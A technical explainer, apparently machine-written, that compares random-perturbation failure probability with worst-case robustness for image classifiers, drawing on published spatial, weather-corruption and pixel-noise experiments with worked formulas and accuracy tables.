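# Failure probability under random image perturbations and worst-case search

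## Two questions about the same set of perturbations

Failure probability and worst-case robustness are two measures of how well a vision network copes with changes to its input image, such as a small shift, rotation, blur or noise. Failure probability is the chance that a randomly drawn change makes the network give a wrong answer. A network is robust in the worst case if no change that the test allows makes it give a wrong answer. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

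Before they release a self-driving car or a diagnostic tool, developers need a safety argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. The choice of measure matters there because a failure probability can help estimate how often harm will occur, but only if nobody picks the perturbations on purpose. Worst-case robustness holds no matter who picks them, but it doesn't measure how often failures happen.

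### Perturbations, sets and distributions

A perception component is the part of a system that turns camera images into statements about the surroundings. The simplest one is an image classifier, a network f that takes an image x and returns one label, such as "car" or "dog", from a fixed list. Each test image comes with a correct label y, and the network is right when f(x) = y.

A perturbation is a change to the image before it reaches the network. Write T(x, z) for the image x after a change with setting z. For a shift combined with a rotation, z consists of three numbers: a horizontal shift δu, a vertical shift δv and an angle θ. In the form that Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave it, T moves the pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre of the image, to

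u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Most of the new positions fall between pixels, so the software interpolates, and it fills the uncovered edges with black. Blur can be even simpler, with a single number for its strength.

The perturbation set S contains all the changed versions of an image that a test allows, for example every rotation up to 30 degrees. The perturbation distribution D is the probability law the test uses to draw from S. It may weight every angle equally or favour small ones. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines reliability requirements for machine vision using a domain of allowed parameters and a distribution over it. A set can also be short enough to list. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption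 at five levels of severity, or 75 in all.

For pixel noise, z holds one number for every value in the image, which is 3,072 numbers even for a small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels. The usual perturbation set is a norm ball, which contains all pixel changes whose size, by a stated measure of length, is within a limit. One common measure is the largest change to any single value. With this measure, the ball contains every change that moves no value by more than, say, 3% of the brightness range.

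A computer can try a fine grid of settings for three parameters but not for 3,072, because even if each value may only go up or down by a fixed amount, there are more than 10^924 combinations. Any test of pixel noise therefore has to draw samples, follow gradients (the directions in which small changes increase the network's error most), or reason mathematically about the whole ball.

### The two quantities

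For one image x with correct label y, the failure probability is

p(x) = P( f(T(x, z)) ≠ y ), with z drawn from D,

and the worst-case indicator is

w(x) = 1 if f(T(x, z)) ≠ y for at least one z in S, and 0 otherwise.

The network is deterministic, so it always gives the same perturbed picture the same label. All the randomness in p(x) comes from the draw of z. A failure probability of 1% therefore means that the network is always wrong on a fixed set of perturbations that makes up 1% of the distribution, and always right on the rest. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) write the failure probability as an integral that adds up the probability of every input on which the network violates the desired property.

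They argued for p(x) on the grounds that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how robust a network is once a single failure has been found, and that most applications can tolerate a small risk. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, added that outside adversarial settings the inputs near a given image need not be equally likely, so a failure on a very improbable one may be acceptable. Neither argument applies if an attacker chooses z, because z is then not drawn from the distribution D. The relevant quantity in that case is w(x), which does not depend on D.

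*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists two other worst-case tests. One searches for the largest radius within which no failure exists, which amounts to evaluating w(x) repeatedly as the perturbation set grows. The other searches for the perturbation that gives the highest loss, a measure of how badly the network performs.

Both quantities belong to a single image. To describe a network, testers average them over n test images:

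mean failure probability = (p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ)) / n
worst-case failure rate = (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)) / n

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. It equals one minus the worst-case failure rate. Random accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly when each image gets one randomly drawn perturbation. It varies from run to run, and its expected value is one minus the mean failure probability.

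### Three images on a grid

Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of two degrees, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings. In this example, the perturbation set consists of these settings, all equally likely. Of three hypothetical test images, the network fails on image A at 8 settings, on image B at 388 and on image C at none.

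| Image | Failing settings | Failure probability p(x) | Worst-case indicator w(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 775 | 1.0% | 1 |
| B | 388 of 775 | 50.1% | 1 |
| C | 0 of 775 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | 17.0% | 2/3 |

So a random perturbation defeats the network about one time in six, while two images in three fail in the worst case.

The three images differ in ways that neither average shows. The 17% comes almost entirely from B, which accounts for 388 of the 396 failures, and it would barely change if A had none. The worst-case rate counts A and B equally, although B fails about fifty times as often. Drawing only one perturbation per image gives a tester even less information, because the network gets all three right with probability 767/775 × 387/775, or about 49%, and the random accuracy is then 100%.

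p(A) depends on the probability of each failing setting as well as the number of them. Suppose the eight settings that make A fail are the extreme ones, which combine the largest shift along both axes with a rotation of 30 degrees either way. If the set stays the same but each extreme shift now has a probability of 5% and each extreme angle 0.1%, all drawn independently, then p(A) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.002, or one in 50,000, down from about one in a hundred. w(A) is still 1. Justifying these probabilities requires knowledge of the camera and its surroundings.

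The two averages can also rank networks in opposite order. A second network that fails on B at all 775 settings, and never on A or C, has a mean failure probability of 33%, about twice the first network's, but its worst-case accuracy is two in three, also twice the first network's. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, illustrate this with medical scans. Training for the worst case might yield a network that withstands every perturbation on 80% of the images but often misclassifies the other 20% under ordinary scanner noise. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if far fewer images are safe against all of them. That preference is sound for scanner noise, but would not be for images that someone had an interest in falsifying.

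Comparing published averages also requires checking which images each one covers. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard network on the CIFAR-10 picture set stays correct with an average probability of 97.64% under small uniform noise, and that 0.0% of images survive AutoAttack, a widely used package of worst-case searches. The first figure is an average over only the images that the network classified correctly before any change, while the second is a share of all test images. Since the network classified 94.85% of the unchanged images correctly, the 97.64% corresponds to roughly 92.6% of the whole test set, ignoring misclassified images that the noise happens to correct. This adjustment makes little difference here because the gap between the two results is so wide.

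In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied the PRBench protocol to images of colorectal tissue. Their smaller network labelled 90.68% of the unchanged images correctly, and its average probability of a correct answer under motion blur was 40.20%. The second figure excludes images that the network mislabelled before any blur was applied, so the difference between the two figures understates the loss. This exclusion matters more when the two figures are closer together.

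### No failure and zero probability

For any network, p(x) cannot exceed w(x) as long as the distribution draws only from the perturbation set. If no perturbation in the set causes a failure, then w(x) = 0 and the failure probability p(x) is also zero, whatever the distribution. A single failing draw proves that w(x) = 1, which is the largest value p(x) can take. It follows that worst-case accuracy cannot exceed expected random accuracy.

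A failure probability of zero proves that no failure exists on the grid of 775 equally likely settings, because the smallest nonzero failure probability there is 1/775, or 0.13%. It does not prove this when the angle can take any value between −30 and 30 degrees with equal likelihood. If the network fails only at exactly 17.25 degrees, the chance of drawing that angle is zero, so p(x) = 0 even though w(x) = 1. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, express this through the essential supremum, an upper limit on the loss that may ignore any set of perturbations with probability zero. It is a weaker adversary than the true maximum. Webb and colleagues equate a failure probability of exactly zero with the classical notion of a verified network, which is correct only if failures on such sets are ignored.

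Isolated failures have little practical importance for most networks. A typical network's label scores change continuously as the image changes, so if a wrong label scores strictly higher than the right one at 17.25 degrees, it also does so at slightly larger and smaller angles, and that small range has a positive probability. A failure can therefore be isolated only if two labels tie exactly. A more realistic cause of a zero failure probability is a distribution that leaves out part of the set, such as one that never draws an angle above 15 degrees when the test allows 30. Testers also can't distinguish zero from a failure probability far too small for any sample to reveal.

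### The perturbed image must keep its label

Both definitions compare the network's prediction on the perturbed image with y, the label of the original. They assume that the perturbation has not changed what the image shows. This holds for a handwritten 6 rotated by 10 degrees, but not for one rotated by 180 degrees, which becomes a 9.

Wang and colleagues separate three meanings of "wrong" that are easy to run together. With x′ for the perturbed image and c for the function that gives every image its true label, they are:

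- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the answer has changed.
- f(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the original's true label.
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer differs from the perturbed image's own true label.

Only the last condition is an error in the ordinary sense, and testers can seldom check it because nobody has labelled the perturbed images. If the perturbation preserves the label, c(x′) = c(x) and the last two conditions coincide. If the network was also right on the original image, all three conditions coincide. A test that counts only changed answers would pass a network that always gives the same wrong label.

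When the assumption fails, the resulting error can be much larger in w than in p. Suppose that one of the 775 settings pushed the object in image C so far out of the frame that the correct label changed, and that the network gave the new label. The test would count this correct answer as a failure, raising p(C) from 0 to only 0.13% but w(C) from 0 to 1. If the network instead kept the old label, both measures would wrongly count its answer as correct.

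The assumption that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged can fail within a norm ball. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) start from a photograph of a rose hip. Strong noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation leave it recognisable, while another perturbation with the same largest pixel change turns it into a picture of something else. A ball wide enough to contain the harmless changes also contains the harmful one, so a network that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong on the altered picture. They conclude that accuracy over such a ball measures stability rather than correctness. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so some draws are certain to break the assumption, as *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) points out. An arbitrarily small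 change can also alter the true label of an image that lies very close to the border between two true classes.

Some researchers choose perturbations that should be harmless by design. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) allows only a finite list of changes that keep the true answer correct, including mild brightness changes and small-angle rotations. Others have people check the perturbed images. For *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), human labellers looked at each original and its perturbed version and judged whether the picture still showed the intended label, showed something else, was unclear or showed nothing meaningful. A less laborious alternative in the same work is to limit the size of the perturbation and accept a few wrong labels.

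Hu and colleagues used human judgement to set the limit. About 2,000 participants tried to recognise cars in pictures altered by eight transformations, including blur, frost and brightness changes. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much visible change people tolerate, on a scale that starts at 0 for no visible loss of quality. The limit for frost was 0.84, and up to that point a network's accuracy should not fall below its accuracy on the original pictures. This kind of limit suits a claim about an average better than a worst-case claim, because it is based on people's performance over many pictures. A single picture that becomes unreadable below the limit barely changes a mean but is enough to set w(x) to 1.

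## Shifts, rotations and weather effects: random draws against search

Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy under random and worst-case shifts and rotations, using the same networks and the same range of perturbations for both. They tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Images could be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted along each axis by up to roughly 10% of their size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

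These networks date from 2017 to 2019, and the ImageNet one was a ResNet-50, a common design of that period. Their percentages don't show how often a current network fails, but the relations between the percentages are more lasting because they follow from how the tests work.

### Four tests of the same networks

Each network went through four tests:

- Random draw: every image gets one random setting, which measures random accuracy.
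- Worst of ten: every image gets ten random settings, and only the one on which the network performs worst counts.
- Gradient search: from a random starting point, the search takes 200 steps in the direction that increases the loss most. Each step is 1% of the parameter range.
- Grid: every image gets all 775 settings from the earlier example, which measures worst-case accuracy on that grid.

For networks with standard training, the shares of test images classified correctly were:

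| Pictures | Unperturbed | Random draw | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |

Random shifts and rotations lower the MNIST network's accuracy by about five percentage points, but a grid search finds at least one setting that causes an error for nearly three in four digits. The MNIST network's accuracy is about 31 points higher than the ImageNet network's under random draws and five points lower under the grid search.

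Combining rotations and shifts lowers worst-case accuracy much more than average accuracy. With rotations alone, the MNIST network got 95.68% right under random draws and 70.98% on the grid. With shifts alone, it got 98.61% and 89.80%. Allowing both lowered random accuracy only to 94.23%, but grid accuracy fell to 26.02%. On the grid, 29.0% of the digits fail under rotations alone and 10.2% under shifts alone, so at most 39.2% fail under one or the other. Since 74.0% fail when both are allowed, at least 34.8% fail only under a combination, and a test that varies one parameter at a time would miss them.

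A shift or rotation can push part of the object out of the frame, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around each picture, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. On ImageNet, random accuracy was then 46.59% and grid accuracy 15.38%, both lower than before. On CIFAR-10, they were 70.23% and 6.55%, somewhat higher than before but with much the same gap. Cropping therefore doesn't explain the failures. The MNIST digits also stay readable, since a network with better training classified 95.79% of them correctly at every setting on the grid.

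### Failures cluster in some images

The worst-of-ten test shows how the failures are spread over the images. If an image has failure probability p, one random draw leaves the network's answer correct with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all do so with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that worst-of-k search finds a failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the earlier three-image example, image A fails at 8 of 775 settings, so ten random draws have a 9.9% chance of finding a failure, and it takes 289 draws to raise that chance to 95%. Image B fails at about half of the settings, so ten draws have a 99.9% chance of finding a failure.

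The expected worst-of-k accuracy on a test set is the average of (1 − p(x))^k over its images. Accuracy on random draws was 60.93% for CIFAR-10, so if every image had the same failure probability, that probability would be 39.07%. Worst-of-ten accuracy would then be 0.6093^10, or about 0.7%, but the measured value was 20.13%. The same calculation gives about 1% for ImageNet, where the measured value was 47.83%, and about 55% for MNIST, where it was 73.32%.

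The failure probability must therefore differ a great deal from image to image. At the opposite extreme from equal probabilities, 39% of the CIFAR-10 images would fail at every setting and 61% at none, so random, worst-of-ten and grid accuracy would all be 61%. The real network lies between the two extremes. For a given random accuracy, unequal failure probabilities give a higher expected worst-of-ten accuracy than equal ones, because (1 − p)^10 is a convex function of p.

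Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation explain part of the unevenness, especially on ImageNet, where they make up 24% of the test set. If these always fail and all the others share one failure probability, the others are classified correctly on 63.39/75.96, or 83.5%, of random draws. The predicted worst-of-ten accuracy then rises from 1% to about 12%. That is still far below the measured 47.83%, so the failure probability must also vary among the images that the network classifies correctly when unperturbed.

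The way the test picks the worst draw could also distort the result. If it picks the draw with the highest loss, it may occasionally choose one that the model classifies correctly with low confidence over one that it misclassifies. This could raise the measured accuracy slightly, but is very unlikely to raise it from 1% to 48%.

Comparing worst-of-ten accuracy with grid accuracy shows that some images fail only rarely. For at least 47% of the MNIST images, 17% of the CIFAR-10 images and 16% of the ImageNet images, the network was correct on all ten random draws but wrong for at least one setting on the grid. An image with a 6.7% failure probability per draw has a 50% chance of passing all ten, so most of these images probably have failure probabilities of a few per cent or less.

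Engstrom and colleagues also counted the grid settings at which each image failed. Most images failed at only a few, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more. On MNIST, about one in ten of the digits that the network had originally classified correctly failed at 20% or more of the settings. These digits account for at least two of the roughly six percentage points by which random accuracy falls short of 100%.

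A random accuracy of 61% therefore doesn't mean that a typical image fails 39% of the time. It also understates the risk of repeated failure. An image on which the network fails under one random perturbation is more likely than average to be fragile, so a second draw on it is more likely than average to fail too. Reporting the distribution of p(x) over the test images, or at least worst-of-k accuracy for a few values of k, would show this.

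### Why gradient search missed so many failures

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.69% under gradient search, slightly higher than under a single random draw. Ten random draws lowered it to 20.13% with only ten runs of the network per image, whereas the gradient search computes 200 gradients.

The cause is the shape of the loss, which Engstrom and colleagues plotted for individual images against the angle and the shift. They found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak and stays there. If the network still gives the right answer at that peak, the search fails, even if a higher peak lies a few degrees away. If the network misclassifies an image at 30% of the settings, ten independent random draws find a failure 97% of the time. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction.

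The failing angles are scattered in the same way. For a single ImageNet picture, they often form several separate ranges with correct answers in between. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* supports this by measuring the share of steps at which a network's label changes as a picture moves gradually. A ResNet-50 changed its label at about 4.8% of the steps when a picture slid sideways one pixel at a time, and at about 6.8% when the picture rotated gradually. These are label changes rather than errors, but a network whose label changes this often between near-identical pictures is likely to have scattered failures.

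*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports the same weakness in gradient search. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks classified 92.19% of the unperturbed pictures correctly, 88.84% under gradient search and 64.26% under grid search. Gradient search alone would therefore have underestimated the loss in accuracy, at about 3 percentage points instead of 28. Gradient search works well for pixel noise, but that is not evidence that it will find failing rotations.

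The grid can also miss failures that lie between its settings, which on CIFAR-10 are 2 degrees or 1.5 pixels apart. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with a finer grid of 7,500 settings, using ten values for each of the two shifts and 75 for the angle. For three CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell from 68.14% to 65.69%, from 70.35% to 68.28% and from 75.89% to 74.58%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the drop was always less than one percentage point.

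That is reassuring for the networks they checked, which were all trained to be robust to shifts and rotations, but they did not repeat the check on standard networks. It would matter little for the standard CIFAR-10 network, whose grid accuracy is already only 2.80%. For the standard ImageNet network, the 31.42% grid accuracy probably overstates worst-case accuracy, because neighbouring shifts on the grid are 12 pixels apart and a ResNet-50 often changes its answer after a shift of one pixel.

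### Training can change one figure much more than the other

The usual remedy for weakness against shifts and rotations is random augmentation, training the network on randomly perturbed pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with worst-of-ten training, which draws ten perturbations of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. Worst-of-ten training takes about six times as long as standard training.

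| Pictures and training | Unperturbed | Random draw | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

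On ImageNet, random augmentation raised random accuracy by 5.2 points and grid accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by ten points. Worst-of-ten training raised random accuracy by 9.8 points and grid accuracy by 21.3, without lowering accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, random augmentation greatly improved both random and grid accuracy. But the networks trained with random augmentation and worst-of-ten training still differed by 10.3 points in grid accuracy, compared with only 1.4 in random accuracy, so a tester who looked only at random accuracy would have seen little reason to use the longer worst-of-ten training.

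This fits the two methods' training objectives. Random augmentation lowers the average loss over the perturbation set, which a few failing settings per image barely affect. Worst-of-ten training uses the worst of ten random draws, so it trains on a failing setting whenever the draws include one.

The two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. Training a CIFAR-10 network against worst-case pixel noise lowered its random accuracy under shifts and rotations from 60.93% to 58.33% but raised its grid accuracy from 2.80% to 6.02%. In a separate comparison, Engstrom and colleagues filled the uncovered edges with a reflection of the picture instead of black. The random accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network rose from 60.76% to 66.42%, while its grid accuracy fell from 8.08% to 5.37%. This detail of the image processing can affect the result, but the size of the effect is uncertain because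 the 8.08% is well above the 2.80% in the main experiment.

The desired behaviour can also be built into the network's design, but the design has to match the perturbation set. Yang and colleagues tested a network whose structure accounts for quarter turns, reflections and shifts. It classified 93.39% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but only 16.85% on the grid, where the rotations are much smaller than a quarter turn. Training with random rotations raised the grid accuracy to 71.64%. Researchers had mostly tested such designs with random transformations, which would have hidden much of the weakness.

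Yang and colleagues got their best results by adding a training penalty for differences between the network's outputs for the original and perturbed pictures. With this penalty, CIFAR-10 grid accuracy reached 78.93%, compared with 71.17% for worst-of-ten training without it. They found the training perturbations for the best network by gradient search, which is a poor test because it can miss the worst perturbation and so give a wrong result. It can still work in training because a perturbation doesn't have to be the worst one to be useful there.

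Low failure probability can also be used to improve worst-case accuracy after training. Engstrom and colleagues had the network classify several slightly shifted and rotated versions of each image and took the most common answer. If an attacker has chosen one of a few bad settings, most of the nearby versions will still get the right label, so the most common answer will be correct. On ImageNet, this raised the standard network's grid accuracy from 31.42% to 40.21% and that of the network with worst-of-ten training from 52.76% to 56.45%. On MNIST, however, the standard network's grid accuracy fell from 26.02% to 18.80%.

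### Fog, snow and blur

Weather effects have many more parameters than a shift or rotation. ImageNet-C, a collection of 75 corruptions, draws most of these parameters at random. For example, it generates a different fog cloud for each image with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of drawing irregular clouds. The benchmark's designers define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over corruptions. This equals the expected random accuracy if each corruption is weighted by its probability in the perturbation distribution.

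They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which they define as the lowest accuracy that a small pixel change can cause. Their formula applies a single pixel change to the whole test set. Worst-case accuracy allows a different change for each image, so it can only be equal or lower on the same set.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, replaced the random draw with a search. They generate fog with the same diamond-square algorithm but choose its parameters by gradient search to make the network give a particular wrong answer. For snow, they optimise the flakes' intensity and direction but leave their positions random. Both searches take 200 steps.

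Both benchmarks publish scores relative to a reference network. Converted back into plain accuracy and averaged over the strengths tested, they give these results for a ResNet-50:

| Test | Classes | Unperturbed | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (ImageNet-C) | 1,000 | 76.1% | 46% | 32% |
| Optimised (Kang and colleagues) | 100 | 94.2% | 12% | 8% |

The network keeps about 60% of its original accuracy under random fog and about 13% under optimised fog. It keeps 43% under random snow and 9% under optimised snow.

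The two results are not directly comparable. The optimised test had 100 classes rather than 1,000, which makes the task easier and the low accuracy more striking. But nobody matched the strength of the fog between the two benchmarks, and denser fog could account for part of the difference. Kang and colleagues show random and optimised versions of a few pictures side by side. The random versions had little effect, while the optimised ones produced confident errors. In the snow example, the optimised flakes did more harm even though they were fainter than the random ones.

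The strongest fog and snow might also hide the object altogether, since the range of strengths could extend far enough to confuse people. But a ResNet-50 trained against the optimised fog still classified 64.7% of the pictures correctly at the greatest strength and about 75% on average over all strengths, so most of the foggy pictures that the standard network misclassified still contained enough information to identify the object.

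Gradient search appears more dependable here than for rotations. When Kang and colleagues cut the search from 200 steps to 50, the results for their specially trained networks hardly changed. Still, 12% and 8% are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because the search targets only one randomly chosen wrong class per image. A search that could target any wrong class would have more ways to succeed.

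As with rotations, training can improve the random result but leave the optimised one almost unchanged. One method adds training pictures repainted in other artistic styles so that the network relies less on surface texture. On ImageNet-C, it reduced a ResNet-50's average error relative to the reference network from 76.7% to 69.3%. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with this kind of training scored 12.1% under optimised fog, up from 11.8%, and 8.5% under optimised snow, up from 8.1%.

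AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each training picture, produced larger gains. It raised accuracy to 21% under optimised fog and 17% under optimised snow, although it used no optimised pictures in training. Training on about a billion images raised a larger network's accuracy from 11% to 20% under fog and from 8% to 14% under snow. Kang and colleagues note that extra data helps far more on many other robustness benchmarks.

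For blur, these two benchmarks give results only for random draws, because Kang and colleagues did not include an optimised blur. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 classified about 39% of images correctly under either defocus or motion blur, 36% under zoom blur and 26% under frosted-glass blur.

A tester can search a blur with a single strength parameter by trying a range of strengths, without a gradient search. If the network fails on an image whenever the blur exceeds some threshold, the failure probability is the probability of drawing a blur above that threshold. On ImageNet-C, which weights its five strengths equally, this probability is 20% for an image that fails only at the strongest level, regardless of how rare such a strong blur is in practice.

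## Pixel noise: why rare random failures coexist with nearby errors

Pixel noise has thousands of parameters, but for many images failure still depends on a single threshold, as it can with blur. This threshold is on how far the noise moves the image in one particular direction. Random noise hardly moves an image in any single direction, so a network can withstand nearly all random noise and still fail after a much smaller change in that particular direction.

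The standard model is Gaussian noise, which changes each of the n values in the image by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The values measure brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The length of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its values.

### A flat boundary

The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where the network's label changes. Suppose it is a flat plane at distance d from image x, and the network is wrong everywhere beyond it. The shortest change that causes an error then has length d and is perpendicular to the plane.

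Only the component of the noise in that direction matters, because moving parallel to the plane never crosses it. This component is a weighted sum of n independent Gaussian values, and the squares of the weights add up to one. It is therefore also Gaussian with standard deviation s, however large n is. The network fails when the component exceeds d, so

p(x) = Φ(−d/s), or equivalently d = −s Φ⁻¹(p),

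where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t.

The total length of the noise does depend on n. Its square is a sum of n squares that average s² each, so the typical length is s√n.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works this out for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. If s = 0.1 and the network fails on 1% of draws, the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The typical noise length is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, so the error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. If the image had only three values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, and the error would be further away than most noisy copies.

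Making failures rarer moves the error away only slowly:

| Failure probability at s = 0.1 | Distance to nearest error | Noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Even when random noise causes an error only once in a billion tries, a change of length 0.60 is still enough to cause one. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values in the image, that change alters each by about 1% of the brightness range, whereas the noise typically alters each by about 10%. The failure probability would have to be around 10^−669 for the nearest error to be as far from the original image as the noisy copies are.

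### Noise of a fixed length

In the formula above, the size of the image has no effect on p(x), because each value receives the same amount of noise however many values there are. If the total length of the noise stays fixed instead, each value in a larger image receives less, and failures become rarer. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, consider noise that is uniform in a ball of radius δ, with a flat boundary at a distance d smaller than δ. They prove that

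p(x) ≤ ½ (1 − d²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is about one in ten million when the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, and about 3 × 10^−28 when the radius is five times that distance.

They also measured this on networks that tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. A gradient search found a nearby error for about 90% of the test images. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of these images. When the perturbations were up to five times as long as the change the search had found, at least one caused an error on 2.6% of the images. At up to ten times that length, this rose to 41%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where each image has about 150,000 values, perturbations up to ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5% of the images.

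Random noise missed the nearby errors on most images, but it found an error on 41% of them, far more than a flat boundary allows. With a chance of one in ten million per draw, 2,000 draws would find an error on about one image in 5,000. One likely reason for the gap is that the search overestimated the distance to the nearest error because it followed a single gradient direction for each image. If the true distance were a little over 60% of the measured one, a flat boundary would give roughly 41%. Another possible reason is that the boundary bends towards the image.

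Sutton and colleagues trace the effect to the margin, the gap between the images and the boundary. In one of their models, each class fills half of a ball, and the two halves have their flat faces opposite each other. When n is large, most points in a half-ball lie very close to its flat face, at a distance that shrinks like 1/√n. The component of fixed-length noise towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so if the two faces touch, the failure probability stays above a positive limit however large n becomes. If there is any fixed gap between the faces, the noise component keeps shrinking but the distance to the boundary does not, and the failure probability falls exponentially. Random sampling can therefore miss nearby errors even when the margin is small.

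### How closely real networks follow the flat model

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of draws fail, then searched for the nearest error using gradient steps. The formula predicts a distance of 2.33 times that noise level, and the distances found for most images were close to this. A CIFAR-10 network trained against worst-case noise deviated most from the formula, and its errors were further away than predicted. The search can only overestimate the distance, since it may miss a closer error.

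The network misclassified one CIFAR-10 picture on about 1.7% of draws at s = 0.05. The formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 from the original, and the search found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies, which cancels the noise that differs between copies and leaves what they have in common. The averaged picture was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, and the network still misclassified it. So the random failures had a shared component that pointed towards the nearby errors.

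A photograph of a panda fits the flat-boundary prediction less well. At s = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at distance 0.25, and a search for that label found one at 0.19. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Either the network mislabels the noisy panda that often, or the region it labels "indri" is much smaller than a flat boundary would make it.

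A clearer exception occurs on MNIST, where a network trained against worst-case noise resists small changes but fails more often than a network with standard training under larger random ones. It has apparently learned to threshold the pixel values, treating each as either dark or light. Small changes seldom move a pixel across the threshold, but larger random ones often do. At s = 0.3, the network classified 78.2% of the noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the network with standard training. When the noise turned random pixels black, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

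### Curved boundaries and random subspaces

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, ask how far an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes. In an input space with n dimensions, a random step has a component towards the boundary of only about 1/√n of its length. If the boundary is flat and the shortest distance to it is d, the image therefore has to move a distance on the order of d√n. For an ImageNet picture, that is nearly 400 times d.

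A tester can also combine random noise with worst-case search by picking a random subspace (m random independent directions and all their combinations) and searching within it for the shortest change that causes an error. With m = 1 this is a single random direction, and with m = n, the total number of dimensions, it is the ordinary worst-case search. For a flat boundary at distance d, the shortest change in the subspace has a length of about d√(n/m). If m is 1% of n, the search therefore finds an error at about 10d, which may still be too small a change to see.

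For curved boundaries, they measure the bend by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. Let R be the radius of this ball at the most sharply bent point, on whichever side is tighter. For two classes and a smooth boundary, they prove that if

d/R ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ₂ n),

then the shortest change in the subspace has a length between 0.875 √ζ₁ and 1.45 √ζ₂ times d√(n/m), with high probability. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the confidence required, and approach 1 as m grows.

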